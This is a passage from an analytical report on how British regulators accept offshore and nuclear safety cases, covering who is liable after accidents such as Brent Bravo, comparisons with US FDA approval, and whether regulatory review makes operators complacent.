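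The licensee then writes a safety case for the change. The safety case must consider hazards during and after the work, any actions it depends on people to take, and any effects on other parts of the site. At Sellafield, this included updating the safety case for the store that would receive the packages. The proposal also introduced new safety equipment and new limits on how the work could be done.

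Before a licensee submits an important modification to ONR, it must have the safety case reviewed by assessors who are independent of the project. The most significant proposals also go to the nuclear safety committee, which must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The committee can give advice only at a meeting with at least five members present, including an independent one. The licensee must send ONR a full record of the meeting within 14 days.

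The committee cannot veto a proposal. The licensee may reject the committee's advice, but must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. ONR can also object to a member, who must then leave the committee. These rules make it difficult for managers to ignore an expert's doubts quietly, but leave the decision with the licensee. ONR tells its inspectors that inadequate internal challenge has contributed to major accidents.

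ONR expects to receive the safety case only after the licensee's final internal committee has cleared it, and typically advises licensees to allow three months for a decision. ONR's lead inspector confirms that the internal review is complete, then decides which specialists to consult and whether to inspect the plant. Under ONR's procedure, inspectors check only a sample of the evidence, chosen according to risk, complexity, novelty and the licensee's record.

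At Sellafield, the inspectors walked round the plant, interviewed key staff and sampled documents. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) gave green ratings for training, staff competence, operating rules, operating instructions and maintenance. Even so, the project inspector concluded only that the company was "progressing towards an adequate state of readiness". Staff had not finished their formal training and assessments, but the inspector was satisfied that the company had a plan to complete them before work started. The inspector also thought the company's internal oversight team had carried out a comprehensive and objective review, and on that basis supported releasing the hold point.

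**Decision and release.** The lead inspector combines the specialists' advice in a project assessment report, which recommends a decision. A more senior official with delegated authority has to accept the report, and another inspector checks the wording of the licence instrument. For exceptionally difficult or contentious decisions, ONR can ask at least two other people for written opinions. To prevent groupthink, they must not discuss their answers until all of them have replied.

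If ONR agrees, it issues the licence instrument and the licensee may proceed. The licensee then has to carry out the work as the safety case describes, update its instructions and records, and confirm that the finished modification matches the approved design. In the Sellafield decision, ONR's inspector relied partly on training that had yet to take place and on the company's promises to fix problems. Managers who relaxed once they had the agreement would be neglecting some of the work that justified it.

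### Talking to ONR before a decision

Inspectors usually meet the licensee before it makes a formal request. They find out what it is planning and can give advice while the design is still easy to change. ONR tells inspectors to use these meetings to "maximise influence", especially if the licensee may depart from good practice or rule out safer options.

In the same guidance, ONR warns that too much early contact can interfere with the licensee's internal processes, affect ONR's independence, and lead to licensees "incorrectly assuming ONRs acceptance of draft/immature proposals". For example, engineers might present an outline design, the inspectors might ask only a few questions, and a manager might report that the regulator is comfortable with it. The company's own reviewers may then be less willing to object, even though ONR has not assessed the design.

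ONR tries to limit the risk by discouraging inspectors from taking drafts. If a project is urgent and they do take one, they should not give formal feedback until the licensee has submitted the final version. Yet inspectors are also supposed to influence the design early, and advice specific enough to be useful will often suggest what ONR would accept. The guidance is good evidence that ONR takes the danger seriously, but it includes no cases or figures, so it does not show how often licensees make this mistake or whether it has affected safety.

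Early contact may well increase. ONR says it has been enhancing early engagement, and *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an article from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes how the reforms around the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce of 2025 encourage more of it.

### Who remains responsible

Under ONR's current guidance, the licensee "is responsible for compliance with all legal requirements" that apply on the site once the licence comes into force. It may use engineers from its parent company, but must retain ultimate responsibility for safety and have enough expertise of its own to specify, supervise and judge their work. A director whose neglect results in a health and safety offence can be prosecuted personally. Compensation after a nuclear accident follows separate rules.

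The licence conditions support ONR's position that the licensee remains responsible, although a regulator has an obvious interest in saying so. They impose duties on the licensee and give ONR discretionary powers. Under the conditions, ONR's approval of a document or consent to an activity does not relieve the licensee of a safety duty, except for discharges under Condition 34. Nor does a hold point limit the licensee's duty to the matters that ONR sampled.

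### Offshore and nuclear decisions compared

Offshore acceptance combines two effects that the nuclear system separates. It allows an activity to start, as consent does, and restricts changes to a document, as approval does, though only material changes. In the nuclear system, ONR can allow one stage of a project to start without endorsing the whole safety case, or restrict changes to one procedure without permitting any particular activity. This separation makes it easier to say exactly what ONR has agreed to, but it also gives a licensee many more occasions to feel reassured.

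In the table, "agreement" means permission for an activity under a derived power.

| | Offshore acceptance | Nuclear consent or agreement | Nuclear approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the decision | Safety case for an installation | A stated activity or stage | A document or arrangement |
| When the duty holder needs it | Before operation, and before a material revision takes effect | Before passing a hold point | When a condition or ONR requires it, and before any later change |
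| Source of the power | Safety case regulations | Licence condition for consent; licensee's own arrangements for agreement | Licence condition |
| Freedom to change the document afterwards | Yes, unless the change is material | Yes, under the licensee's change procedures, which may require a new permission | Only with ONR's approval |
| Who keeps the duty to be safe | Operator or owner | Licensee | Licensee |

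## Who is liable after an accident at an accepted installation?

After a serious offshore accident, prosecutors may charge the operator, and injured workers and bereaved families may sue. The regulator that accepted the safety case usually takes part as an investigator or witness and is hardly ever a defendant.

### The burden of proof in a criminal trial

Breaking one of the general duties in the 1974 Act is a crime, and the regulator's acceptance of a company's safety case is not a defence under the Act. The company's defence is that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), "it shall be for the accused to prove" this. The offshore safety case regulations of 2015 apply the same rule.

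In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only prove a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work. They do not have to identify what the employer should have done differently. If gas escaped into a compartment where people were working, the escape would largely prove the offence. The operator would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

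Defendants have challenged section 40 because the prosecution must normally prove every part of a criminal case. In *R v Davies* (2003), a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that a jury might convict an employer while still doubting whether the employer could have done more, but it upheld section 40. In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors also challenged section 40, after a resident died from burns in a scalding bath. They argued that it should require a defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. Lord Justice Bean refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies*.

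Bean summarised the reasons in *Davies*. Employers have chosen to run a regulated business and must be taken to have accepted the controls that go with it. They know the facts they need for their defence, and in a complicated case nobody else may have the expertise. Harold Walker, a minister, had made a similar point in Parliament soon after the Act passed, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because their duty required it (Hansard, 1975). This applies especially to an operator that has had to write a safety case.

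The court in *Davies* was also concerned that, if the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on what the enforcing authority thought the company should have done, instead of on what the company had done or ought to have done. Acceptance of a safety case is also an enforcing authority's opinion. *Davies* was not about safety cases, but the court's reasoning suggests that a judge would not treat HSE's favourable opinion as decisive.

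### Acceptance as evidence and mitigation

An accepted case could still help an operator prove its defence, because the operator could point out that HSE's specialists had considered its measures and found nothing more it reasonably ought to do.

How much acceptance helps the operator as evidence depends on whether the specialists considered the measure at issue in the trial. For the platform with the wrong fire wall, described earlier, it would help very little, because HSE had relied on the operator's two-hour figure. It would help more if HSE had known the true figure, discussed a stronger wall with the operator and agreed that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Even then, the jury would decide for itself and might think that HSE had been wrong.

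The Supreme Court gave considerable weight to official guidance in a civil case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Knitting workers had lost hearing in factories where the noise was below 90 decibels, the limit in a 1972 government code of practice. By three votes to two, the court held that an ordinary employer could reasonably have relied on the code until the late 1980s. Employers who knew more than was in the code had to act sooner. An operator usually knows more about its platform than the regulator does, so it would have less protection under the same reasoning.

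An operator might also argue that any prosecution would be unfair. In *Postermobile v Brent London Borough Council* (1997), council officers had told an advertising company that it did not need consent for some temporary hoardings. The High Court held that the council's later prosecution of the company was an abuse of process. An operator might succeed with the same argument if it did what HSE had specifically told it was lawful. Acceptance alone would be weak support for that argument, since HSE does not verify the facts in a safety case.

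Acceptance may also matter at sentencing. The sentencing guideline in England and Wales bases company fines on culpability, the harm risked and turnover. A good safety record and effective procedures can reduce the fine, and an accepted safety case is some evidence of both. But a safety case also records what the operator knew, so it will probably help the prosecution more than the defence if it identifies a hazard and includes a precaution that the operator promised but never took.

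### Shell and the deaths on Brent Bravo

Shell's Brent Bravo platform stood on hollow concrete legs in the North Sea. In November 2002 a technician found a one-millimetre hole in a drain line inside one of the legs. The line was safety-critical because its failure could cause a major accident. According to Sheriff Colin Harris's findings (Harris, in *Fatal Accident Inquiry*, 2006), the crew covered the hole with a piece of neoprene and two jubilee clips. This repair broke Shell's own standards and required approval from engineers onshore, who had not approved it.

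By August 2003 the patch was leaking badly. An emergency shutdown valve that had been unreliable for about three years also failed a test that month, but the platform resumed production on 22 August. On 11 September, Sean McCue and Keith Moncrieff went down the leg, apparently to replace the rubber. They had no permit to work, and nobody had isolated the line. About 19 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, partly because the shutdown valve had seized open. Both men died from inhaling the vapour.

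HSE had almost certainly accepted Brent Bravo's safety case by then. An early HSE evaluation of the offshore regulations states that operating without an accepted case would be unlawful after 30 November 1995, and the platform was still producing oil eight years later. Shell pleaded guilty to three breaches of health and safety law, and in April 2005 a sheriff fined it £900,000. According to BBC News' *Shell fined £900,000 over deaths* (2005), this was thought to be the largest fine for a North Sea accident until then. The sheriff cited a "substantial catalogue of errors" but gave Shell credit for pleading guilty early. A Shell director said the company felt "100% responsible".

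Because Shell pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether acceptance helped the company, but it is hard to see how it could have. By accepting the case, HSE at most agreed that Shell's system for controlling repairs looked adequate on paper. The deaths happened because people on the platform and onshore did not follow that system.

Shell may also have had a more recent reassurance from HSE. Jake Molloy of the offshore union OILC told the BBC that his union had complained to HSE about Shell in March 2003, and that in August HSE had said there was no risk to staff. An HSE inspector responded to the criticism by citing the 15 enforcement notices HSE had served on Shell in the previous year. If Molloy was right, Shell was taken to court even though HSE had given a favourable view three weeks before the deaths.

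More recent cases have gone the same way:

- **Brent Charlie.** Shell left a temporary pipe in a leg of this platform for seven years after it should have removed it. The pipe corroded and failed in May 2017, releasing gas and oil that endangered 176 people. Shell admitted two charges under the offshore fire and explosion regulations, and a sheriff fined it £560,000 in November 2025, as HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* records.
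- **Valaris 121.** In January 2023 waves dislodged a section of plastic grating on this drilling rig, and a worker was lost at sea. The owner, Ensco, pleaded guilty under section 3 of the 1974 Act and paid a £267,000 fine. According to HSE's *Offshore firm fined following death of worker on Valaris 121*, the company later replaced all such grating in its fleet with steel.
- **A Shell terminal on the Firth of Forth.** A violent release of propane burned a worker at this onshore site, where the law does not require an accepted safety case. Shell's own later review found that a further precaution had been reasonably practicable. The fine in May 2026 was £450,000, according to HSE's *Worker burned after Shell safety failures triggered violent propane release* (2026).

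The results of these four prosecutions do not suggest that offshore companies receive lighter treatment because a regulator accepted their safety cases. They cannot show more than that, because the prosecutions differ so much in date and harm and all ended in guilty pleas. The legal argument that acceptance is not a defence rests on the wording of the statutes and the reasoning in *Davies* and *Chargot*.

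### Suing the operator

Injured workers can also claim compensation from the operator or their employer. Until 2013, someone injured by a breach of health and safety regulations could usually sue for the breach itself, but Parliament then removed that right for most new accidents. In a judgment published by the National Archives, the claimant therefore had to sue for negligence, which requires proving that the defendant was careless.

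Acceptance is therefore probably more useful to an operator in a civil claim than in a criminal trial. In a civil claim, the operator no longer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. It can answer an allegation of carelessness by showing that a competent regulator examined its plans and found them adequate, much as the employers in *Baker* relied on the noise code. This will not help if the accident happened because the operator failed to carry out those plans.

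### Suing the regulator for a careless decision

Suppose HSE's assessor misreads a plainly inadequate calculation, HSE accepts the safety case, and the operator then loses its platform in an accident that injures some of the crew. English courts have treated claims by regulated businesses very differently from claims by injured people.

An operator that sued the regulator for accepting its safety case would almost certainly lose. In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the owner of a light aircraft sued the aviation regulator, which had certified the aircraft as airworthy before it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the regulator owed him no duty of care. The owner was responsible for maintaining his aircraft, and the regulator supervised owners to protect the public, not to protect owners from their own mistakes.

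The Court of Appeal took a similar view of HSE in 1998, in a case described in LawTeacher's *Harris v Evans* (2018). The claimant ran bungee jumps from a mobile crane, and an HSE inspector examined the business in 1993. The inspector's advice led local councils to stop the jumps, and the claimant argued that the advice was careless and had cost him his business. The court dismissed the claim because the 1974 Act already gave businesses a way to appeal against enforcement notices, and because the judges thought that inspectors who feared lawsuits might become too cautious about protecting the public. They left open a possible claim where an inspector's demand had itself created a new danger. An operator might use that exception if HSE insisted on a change to a platform and the change caused an explosion.

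The summary in *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* describes the inspector's duty as one owed to members of the public. The court did not have to decide whether an injured member of the public could have sued him, because nobody had been injured.

Financial losses are especially hard to recover. In Lloyd's Law Reports' *Reeman and Another v. Department of Transport and Others* (1997), a couple bought a fishing boat that carried an official safety certificate. A government surveyor had made an arithmetical error in calculating the boat's stability, and the department withdrew the certificate. The Court of Appeal rejected the couple's claim because the purpose of the certificate was to keep people safe at sea, and buyers could not treat it as a guarantee of the boat's value. In vLex's *Welton v North Cornwall District Council*, from the same period, the owners of a guest house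 did win after paying for extensive kitchen alterations that a council officer wrongly told them the law required. The judges in *Harris* declined to extend that decision.

*Perrett v Collins* (1998) is the best authority for an injured worker. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998) summarises the facts. Collins built an aircraft from a kit. An inspector approved the construction and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the association he worked with issued a certificate that it was fit to fly. The aircraft crashed because its propeller did not match its gearbox, and a passenger was injured.

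The Court of Appeal rejected the argument by the inspector and the association that they owed the passenger no duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse treated this as an ordinary case of careless conduct that had foreseeably injured someone. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without the certificate, the inspection was meant to prevent this kind of accident, and the passenger had to rely on other people's checks. Collins had built the aircraft badly, but this did not excuse the people who had passed it.

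A crew member on a platform is in much the same position as that passenger. The platform may not operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case, and the regulator assesses the case to protect the people aboard. Barrell defended acceptance as an assurance to the workforce. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the House of Lords treated control over the danger as central to cases like *Perrett*, and a regulator that can keep a platform shut has a good deal of control.

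A claim against HSE would differ from *Perrett* because the inspector there examined the aircraft itself and certified that it was airworthy, whereas HSE assesses a document and does not certify the installation. Supreme Court decisions since 2015, mostly about the police and local councils, have also made such claims harder. They hold that a public body does not owe people a duty to protect them from others merely because Parliament has given it the power to do so. A duty normally arises only if the body made matters worse, took on responsibility for the person, or had special control over the source of danger.

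The courts came close to deciding the question for HSE after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people. Thames Trains, whose driver had passed a red signal, wanted HSE to contribute to the compensation because of how its railway inspectors had dealt with the signalling. In 2003 the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim without a trial, which established only that the claim was arguable.

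Under present law, an injured worker who sued HSE would have a serious argument but would more likely lose than win. The worker's chances would improve if HSE had inspected the defective equipment, known that it was dangerous and accepted the safety case anyway.

Canadian judges have gone further. After a fatal crash involving a small airline, the trial judge put one third of the blame on the government because its aviation inspectors had known about the airline's poor practices and had done little more than issue warnings. The appeal judgment in the Federal Courts Reports confirmed that the inspectors owed passengers a duty of care and that their inaction had contributed to the airline's lax approach to safety. It treated the inspectors as officials applying known rules rather than policy-makers weighing up the future of an industry.

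### Compensation after a nuclear accident

Most of these arguments don't arise under nuclear law. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes the licensee liable for injury or property damage caused by nuclear material on its site, even if the licensee was not careless. A neighbour with a radiation injury would still have to prove that a release from the site caused it. The licensee has very few defences, one of which is that the damage resulted from armed conflict.

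The Act also provides that no other person is liable for the same damage, with limited exceptions. Lawyers call this "channelling", because it directs claims to the licensee. Without it, the companies that supplied a reactor's pumps or steel might each need to insure against a major nuclear accident, and victims might spend years establishing whose component had failed. "No other person" appears to include ONR, so if ONR carelessly consented to a restart and a release followed, the victims would claim from the licensee.

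In return, Parliament limited what the licensee has to pay. The limit for a standard site, such as a power station, was £140 million until it became €700 million on 1 January 2022. It rises by €100 million a year, to €1.1 billion in 2026 and €1.2 billion from January 2027. Less hazardous sites have lower limits. The licensee must have insurance or other financial cover, and ONR tells applicants that arranging this is a separate process alongside licensing. Governments provide compensation above the licensee's limit, up to a total of about €1.5 billion.

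ONR's decisions do not affect this liability. A licensee that followed an approved procedure exactly would pay the same compensation as one that ignored it. The public carries part of the financial risk because the state contributes after a very large accident, but the state does so under every licence, regardless of how ONR performed.

### When official approval does protect a company

American law on medical products shows that a legislature can make official approval a defence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest medical devices and all new medicines before companies sell them. The Supreme Court has ruled that approval usually protects device makers from claims by injured patients, but makers of branded medicines usually remain liable.

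*Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst when a doctor inflated it in Charles Riegel's artery. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, arguing that it had designed and labelled the catheter carelessly. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, premarket approval. Federal law prohibits states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

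The court ruled eight to one for Medtronic. It reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on a particular device, since the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A jury verdict that the catheter should have had a different design would impose a different requirement under state law, which the statute prohibited. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

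*Wyeth v Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. A clinician injected it into Diana Levine's arm by a method that carried a risk of the drug entering an artery. It did, and she lost her hand and forearm to gangrene. A Vermont jury found that the label should have contained a stronger warning, although the FDA had approved the existing label.

This time the court ruled for the patient, by six votes to three. Congress had passed no equivalent ban on state claims about medicines. FDA rules also allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning before obtaining approval, so it could have obeyed both the state and the FDA. The court held that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label at all times. It also thought that lawsuits helped reveal dangers that the FDA, with thousands of medicines to monitor, might miss.

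The most important difference was that Congress had restricted state claims about devices but not about medicines. Freedom to change the product also mattered. In *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011), the court protected manufacturers of generic medicines from claims about inadequate warnings, even though Congress had not prohibited those claims. It did so because the manufacturers had to use the same label as the branded product and could not strengthen it themselves.

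| | Can the company improve safety without fresh approval? | Does approval or acceptance block victims' claims? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device with premarket approval | Mostly not | Yes, unless the company broke federal requirements |
| US branded medicine | Yes, by strengthening its warnings | Usually not |
| British offshore installation | Yes, unless the change is material | No |
| Arrangement approved under a British nuclear licence | No | No |

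An offshore operator resembles Wyeth because it can improve its platform after acceptance, and must do so if an improvement is reasonably practicable. A nuclear licensee with an approved procedure is closer to Medtronic because it may not change the procedure on its own, but Parliament has not protected it from victims' claims. The comparison is limited because the American cases were about conflicts between federal and state law, which do not arise in the same form in Britain. But the cases do show that lawmakers can choose whether an official decision carries protection from lawsuits, and some proposals for outside review of AI developers would include that protection.

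### How the regulator answers for its decisions

Criminal law hardly applies to the regulator. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows juries to convict an organisation when gross failures in its management cause a death, but it generally excludes the duties that public authorities owe when they carry out statutory inspections. After a fatal explosion, an operator could be charged under the Act, but the body that inspected the platform could not, unless the victim was, for example, its own employee.

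A crew member who believed that HSE had accepted a bad safety case could seek judicial review, normally within three months. The court would consider whether HSE had misunderstood the law, followed an unfair procedure or made a decision that no reasonable regulator could have made. It would not decide whether the platform was safe, and judges give expert regulators considerable latitude on technical questions. A successful claimant would usually get a new decision but no compensation. The time limit also makes judicial review a poor remedy for mistakes discovered only after an accident.

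**Inquiries.** A public inquiry can examine a regulator much more thoroughly, though it cannot rule on anyone's criminal or civil liability. As a result of the Piper Alpha inquiry, the Department of Energy lost its responsibility for offshore safety, a severe penalty for an institution but one that came only after a disaster.

Most accidents do not lead to an inquiry of that kind. In November 2003 a minister told the Commons that the Health and Safety Commission did not think one appropriate for Brent Bravo (Hansard, 2003). The commission supervised HSE, so it had some interest in the answer. The fatal accident inquiry lasted 38 days and heard 61 witnesses, including several HSE inspectors. By law, Sheriff Harris could consider only the circumstances of the two deaths. He left aside what might have happened to the platform and its crew if the vapour had ignited, which he thought more suitable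 for a general inquiry. All the precautions and defects he listed concerned Shell's management of the platform. Neither the prosecution nor the inquiry produced a finding on whether HSE had supervised the platform properly.

**Human rights.** Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life, and this duty applies directly to regulators. The leading case on industrial hazards is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). A methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had buried nearby homes and killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must have effective rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities and must respond properly when people die, and that Turkey had failed to do either.

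Victims can rely on Article 2 in British courts under the Human Rights Act 1998. A family might succeed if HSE knew of a real and immediate risk to the crew and took no reasonable steps to avoid it, or if the whole system of assessment was inadequate. One careless assessment within a reasonable system would probably not be enough.

### Should the regulator be liable?

A regulator can therefore carelessly allow a dangerous platform to start operating and pay nothing to the people it was supposed to protect. The objection is that this gives the regulator power without accountability. Negligence law exists partly to compensate victims and partly to make people take care, and protecting the regulator from liability defeats both aims. Injured workers suffer most if the operator is insolvent or has too little insurance.

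The usual objection to making regulators liable is that it would make them defensive. A regulator that might have to pay for an unsafe acceptance, but not for an unnecessary refusal, would have an incentive to refuse. It might demand more studies to protect itself, and inspectors might avoid giving informal advice that a lawyer could later quote. *Harris v Evans* largely protects regulators from claims by businesses harmed by excessive caution, so allowing only accident victims to claim would create this imbalance.

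The reply is plausible, but judges have mostly based it on intuition. When the Law Commission examined the liability of public bodies between 2008 and 2010, it could not find reliable figures even for the compensation those bodies were already paying. The Canadian ruling shows that a court can hold aviation inspectors liable without stopping aviation, but it does not show whether the inspectors became more cautious afterwards. Some extra caution might also be desirable if a regulator has been accepting safety cases too readily.

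A better argument against making regulators liable is that operators, who created the risk, could pass part of the cost to the taxpayer. Anyone who has to compensate a victim can normally seek a contribution from others liable for the same harm, as Thames Trains tried to do with HSE. If regulators owed victims a duty, operators would have a reason to search the assessment file after every accident for something the inspectors had missed. Parliament could prevent this by letting victims sue the regulator but barring operators from claiming a contribution. That would answer much of the objection about accountability without reducing what the operator has to pay.

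## Why might an accepted safety case make an operator less careful?

An operator is still liable after the regulator accepts its safety case, so it has good reason to keep looking for danger. But it depends on its engineers and managers to notice danger, and few of them expect to face a court themselves. Writers on safety have proposed several ways in which acceptance could make these employees less careful, while research on accountability suggests that expecting scrutiny can make people more careful.

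### Writing for the assessor

Engineers who know that a regulator will judge their safety case may try to satisfy the regulator instead of finding out what could go wrong. Charles Haddon-Cave, a judge who had reviewed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, made a similar criticism of military safety cases in a speech to the nuclear industry, describing a culture of "paper safety" in which contractors produced long, obscure documents with little input from the people who operated the equipment (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Aerossurance's summary of his review, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, includes the complaint that authors wrote safety cases to give the answer they wanted, that the aircraft was safe. Auditors then tended to check the process used to produce the case, not its contents.

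No regulator outside the Ministry of Defence had to accept the Nimrod safety case, so paper safety can develop without an outside regulator. A contractor writing a safety case for a paying customer has much the same incentive as an operator writing one for HSE.

Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. In *Do the Right Thing*, a marketing study, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Advertising is more a matter of taste than fire protection is, so the effect may be weaker among engineers. It would probably be strongest where the company knows what the assessor likes to see.

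### Relying on the next check

People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan used this idea to question plans for more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure, for three reasons:

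- **Shirking.** Each guard may rely on the others to be alert.
- **Common-mode error.** One cause can defeat several layers of protection at once, for example if one of the extra guards is working for the attackers.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

All three could happen with a safety case. An engineer might leave a doubtful calculation alone because HSE's specialist will look at it. The operator and the regulator might both rely on the same wrong figure, as in the invented fire wall example. And a manager who believes that acceptance has made the platform safer might be more willing to postpone maintenance.

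The design researcher Don Norman endorsed Sagan's argument and added a fourth reason in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, but a simulation only shows what would follow if guards behaved as the programmer assumed. In a reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn cited interviews suggesting that extra guards had caused problems at some American plants. But he pointed out that none of this showed that more guards would fail to improve security overall, and said that Sagan acknowledged this.

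### Overrating the regulator

Acceptance is some evidence that a safety case is sound, but managers may overestimate how strong that evidence is. Suppose one case in ten contains a serious flaw, and the regulator accepts every sound case and 80% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 cases, it accepts 90 sound ones and 8 flawed ones, so about 8% of accepted cases are flawed. A manager who believes the regulator accepts only 20% of flawed cases would put the figure at about 2% and see much less reason to keep checking.

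Norway's offshore regulator believes that something like this happened there in the 1970s, when it enforced detailed rules through inspections and orders. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Early years*, companies relied on the orders that followed each inspection and did not take full responsibility for their own decisions. They only had to correct the faults inspectors found, without dealing with the causes, according to *Safety and responsibility*, a guide the regulator published under its previous name, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway. Guidelines issued in 1979 emphasised that the companies were responsible for safety, and the regulator gradually replaced many of its detailed rules with goals. It still warns, in Havtil's *Safety and responsibility* (2024), that governing the industry in detail could make companies less aware of their responsibilities.

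This is one of the few accounts in which a regulator says its own methods made companies passive. But the regulator was describing events from decades earlier, in publications that defend its present approach. Inspectors who issue detailed orders also take over more of a company's thinking than assessors who accept a document the company wrote.

### Following the document instead of looking for danger

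The offshore duty to follow an accepted case is sensible, but it may encourage managers to focus on compliance. A supervisor can easily prove that the crew tested a pump every month, but would find it harder to prove that anybody asked whether monthly tests were still frequent enough. Managers may also avoid asking because the answer could mean more paperwork.

Following procedures protects people less than it seems to if the procedures do not work well. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, noted that companies in high-hazard industries often rely on two-person or independent checks, sometimes as a formal claim in a safety case, despite a lack of supporting evidence. A crew could therefore carry out every check in an accepted case and still face more risk than the case assumes.

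Haddon-Cave also complained of safety cases that became "shelf-ware", which people put away and did not use. Whether people ignore a safety case or follow it mechanically, nobody is comparing it with the actual equipment.

### Preparing for scrutiny

Wilkinson and Barrell thought that much of a safety case's value comes from preparing it. If they were right, expecting an expert to read it may add to that value. Engineers might recheck a calculation because they expect to have to explain it, or look for the old test certificate before the assessor asks for it.

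In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people behave when they expect to have to justify themselves. They found that this kind of accountability could reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking if people learned about it before forming an opinion and did not know their audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. Tetlock later told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability virtually always affects decisions, but not always for the better.

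A regulator's specialists meet several of these conditions, since they are well informed, have a legal reason to ask, and want to see the reasoning. But HSE publishes its assessment principles, so operators know a good deal about what its assessors think. Timing is also a problem, because people who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. Even when an operator sends in its design notification, the engineers may already have a preferred layout, and most of the important decisions about an old platform were made decades ago. If these findings apply to companies, the prospect of assessment should improve new designs more than it improves safety cases for existing installations.

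Norway's regulator has also described scrutiny making companies more careful. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *What yields the best effect* reports that when the regulator began asking companies for the results of their follow-up work, virtually all of them took extensive steps to check that they had carried out the necessary measures. Some held special meetings before they closed a case. This is again the regulator's own account, but it suggests that the kind of question matters, because a company has to check its work to answer a question about results.

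### How much carelessness would cancel the benefit?

Review may still improve safety even if it makes an operator less careful, because the reviewer catches some of what the operator misses. A simple calculation shows how much less careful the operator would have to become for review to reduce safety.

Let m0 be the probability that the operator misses a flaw when nobody will review its work, and m1 the probability that it misses the flaw when somebody will. Let q be the share of the missed flaws that the reviewer also misses. Without review, a flaw survives with probability m0. With review, it survives only if both the operator and the reviewer miss it, which has probability m1 × q. Review therefore makes things worse only if

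m1 × q > m0.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates. An operator working without review is assumed to miss 10% of flaws (m0 = 0.10).

| Share of flaws the reviewer misses (q) | Flaws that survive if the operator stays as careful as before | Operator's miss rate (m1) that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 12.5% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 10.5% |

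If the reviewer catches half of the flaws, the operator's flaw rate would have to double before complacency cancelled the benefit of review. If the reviewer relies on the operator's own data and misses 80% of the flaws, a rise in that rate from 10% to 12.5% is enough. A weak review is therefore more dangerous than a strong one that causes the same complacency.

The prospect of review could instead make the operator more careful. If the operator then missed only 8% of flaws, even a reviewer who missed 80% of those would reduce the surviving flaws to 6.4%. About half of that improvement would come from the operator's extra care.

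The formula ignores differences in how serious flaws are, and it assumes that somebody corrects every flaw the reviewer finds. *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (newsinenglish.no, 2019) reports that Norway's auditor general, Per-Kristian Foss, called it "extremely serious" that the country's offshore regulator had little impact on companies' safety measures. For the purposes of the formula, a flaw that the regulator finds but the company doesn't correct counts as one the regulator missed.

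The value of q may also change when the operator becomes less careful. A careful operator misses mainly obscure flaws, which a reviewer would probably miss too. If its engineers stop checking their arithmetic, many of the extra mistakes will be easy to spot, and the reviewer will catch a larger share. This makes review safer than the table implies, but it does not help if the engineers stop checking facts that the reviewer never sees, such as whether a valve still closes.

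Many flaws also develop only after acceptance, like the leaking patch on Brent Bravo. Suppose an installation develops 100 flaws, 40 in the original safety case and 60 later. If the operator misses 10% of each group, 10 flaws remain. If the regulator then catches half of the missed flaws in the safety case and none of the later ones, 8 remain. But if acceptance makes the operator slightly complacent, and it misses 8 of the later flaws instead of 6, the total is back to 10, even though its miss rate for those flaws has risen only from 10% to about 13%. Inspections after acceptance therefore matter, because they are the regulator's main chance to catch the later flaws.

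### Experiments on double-checking

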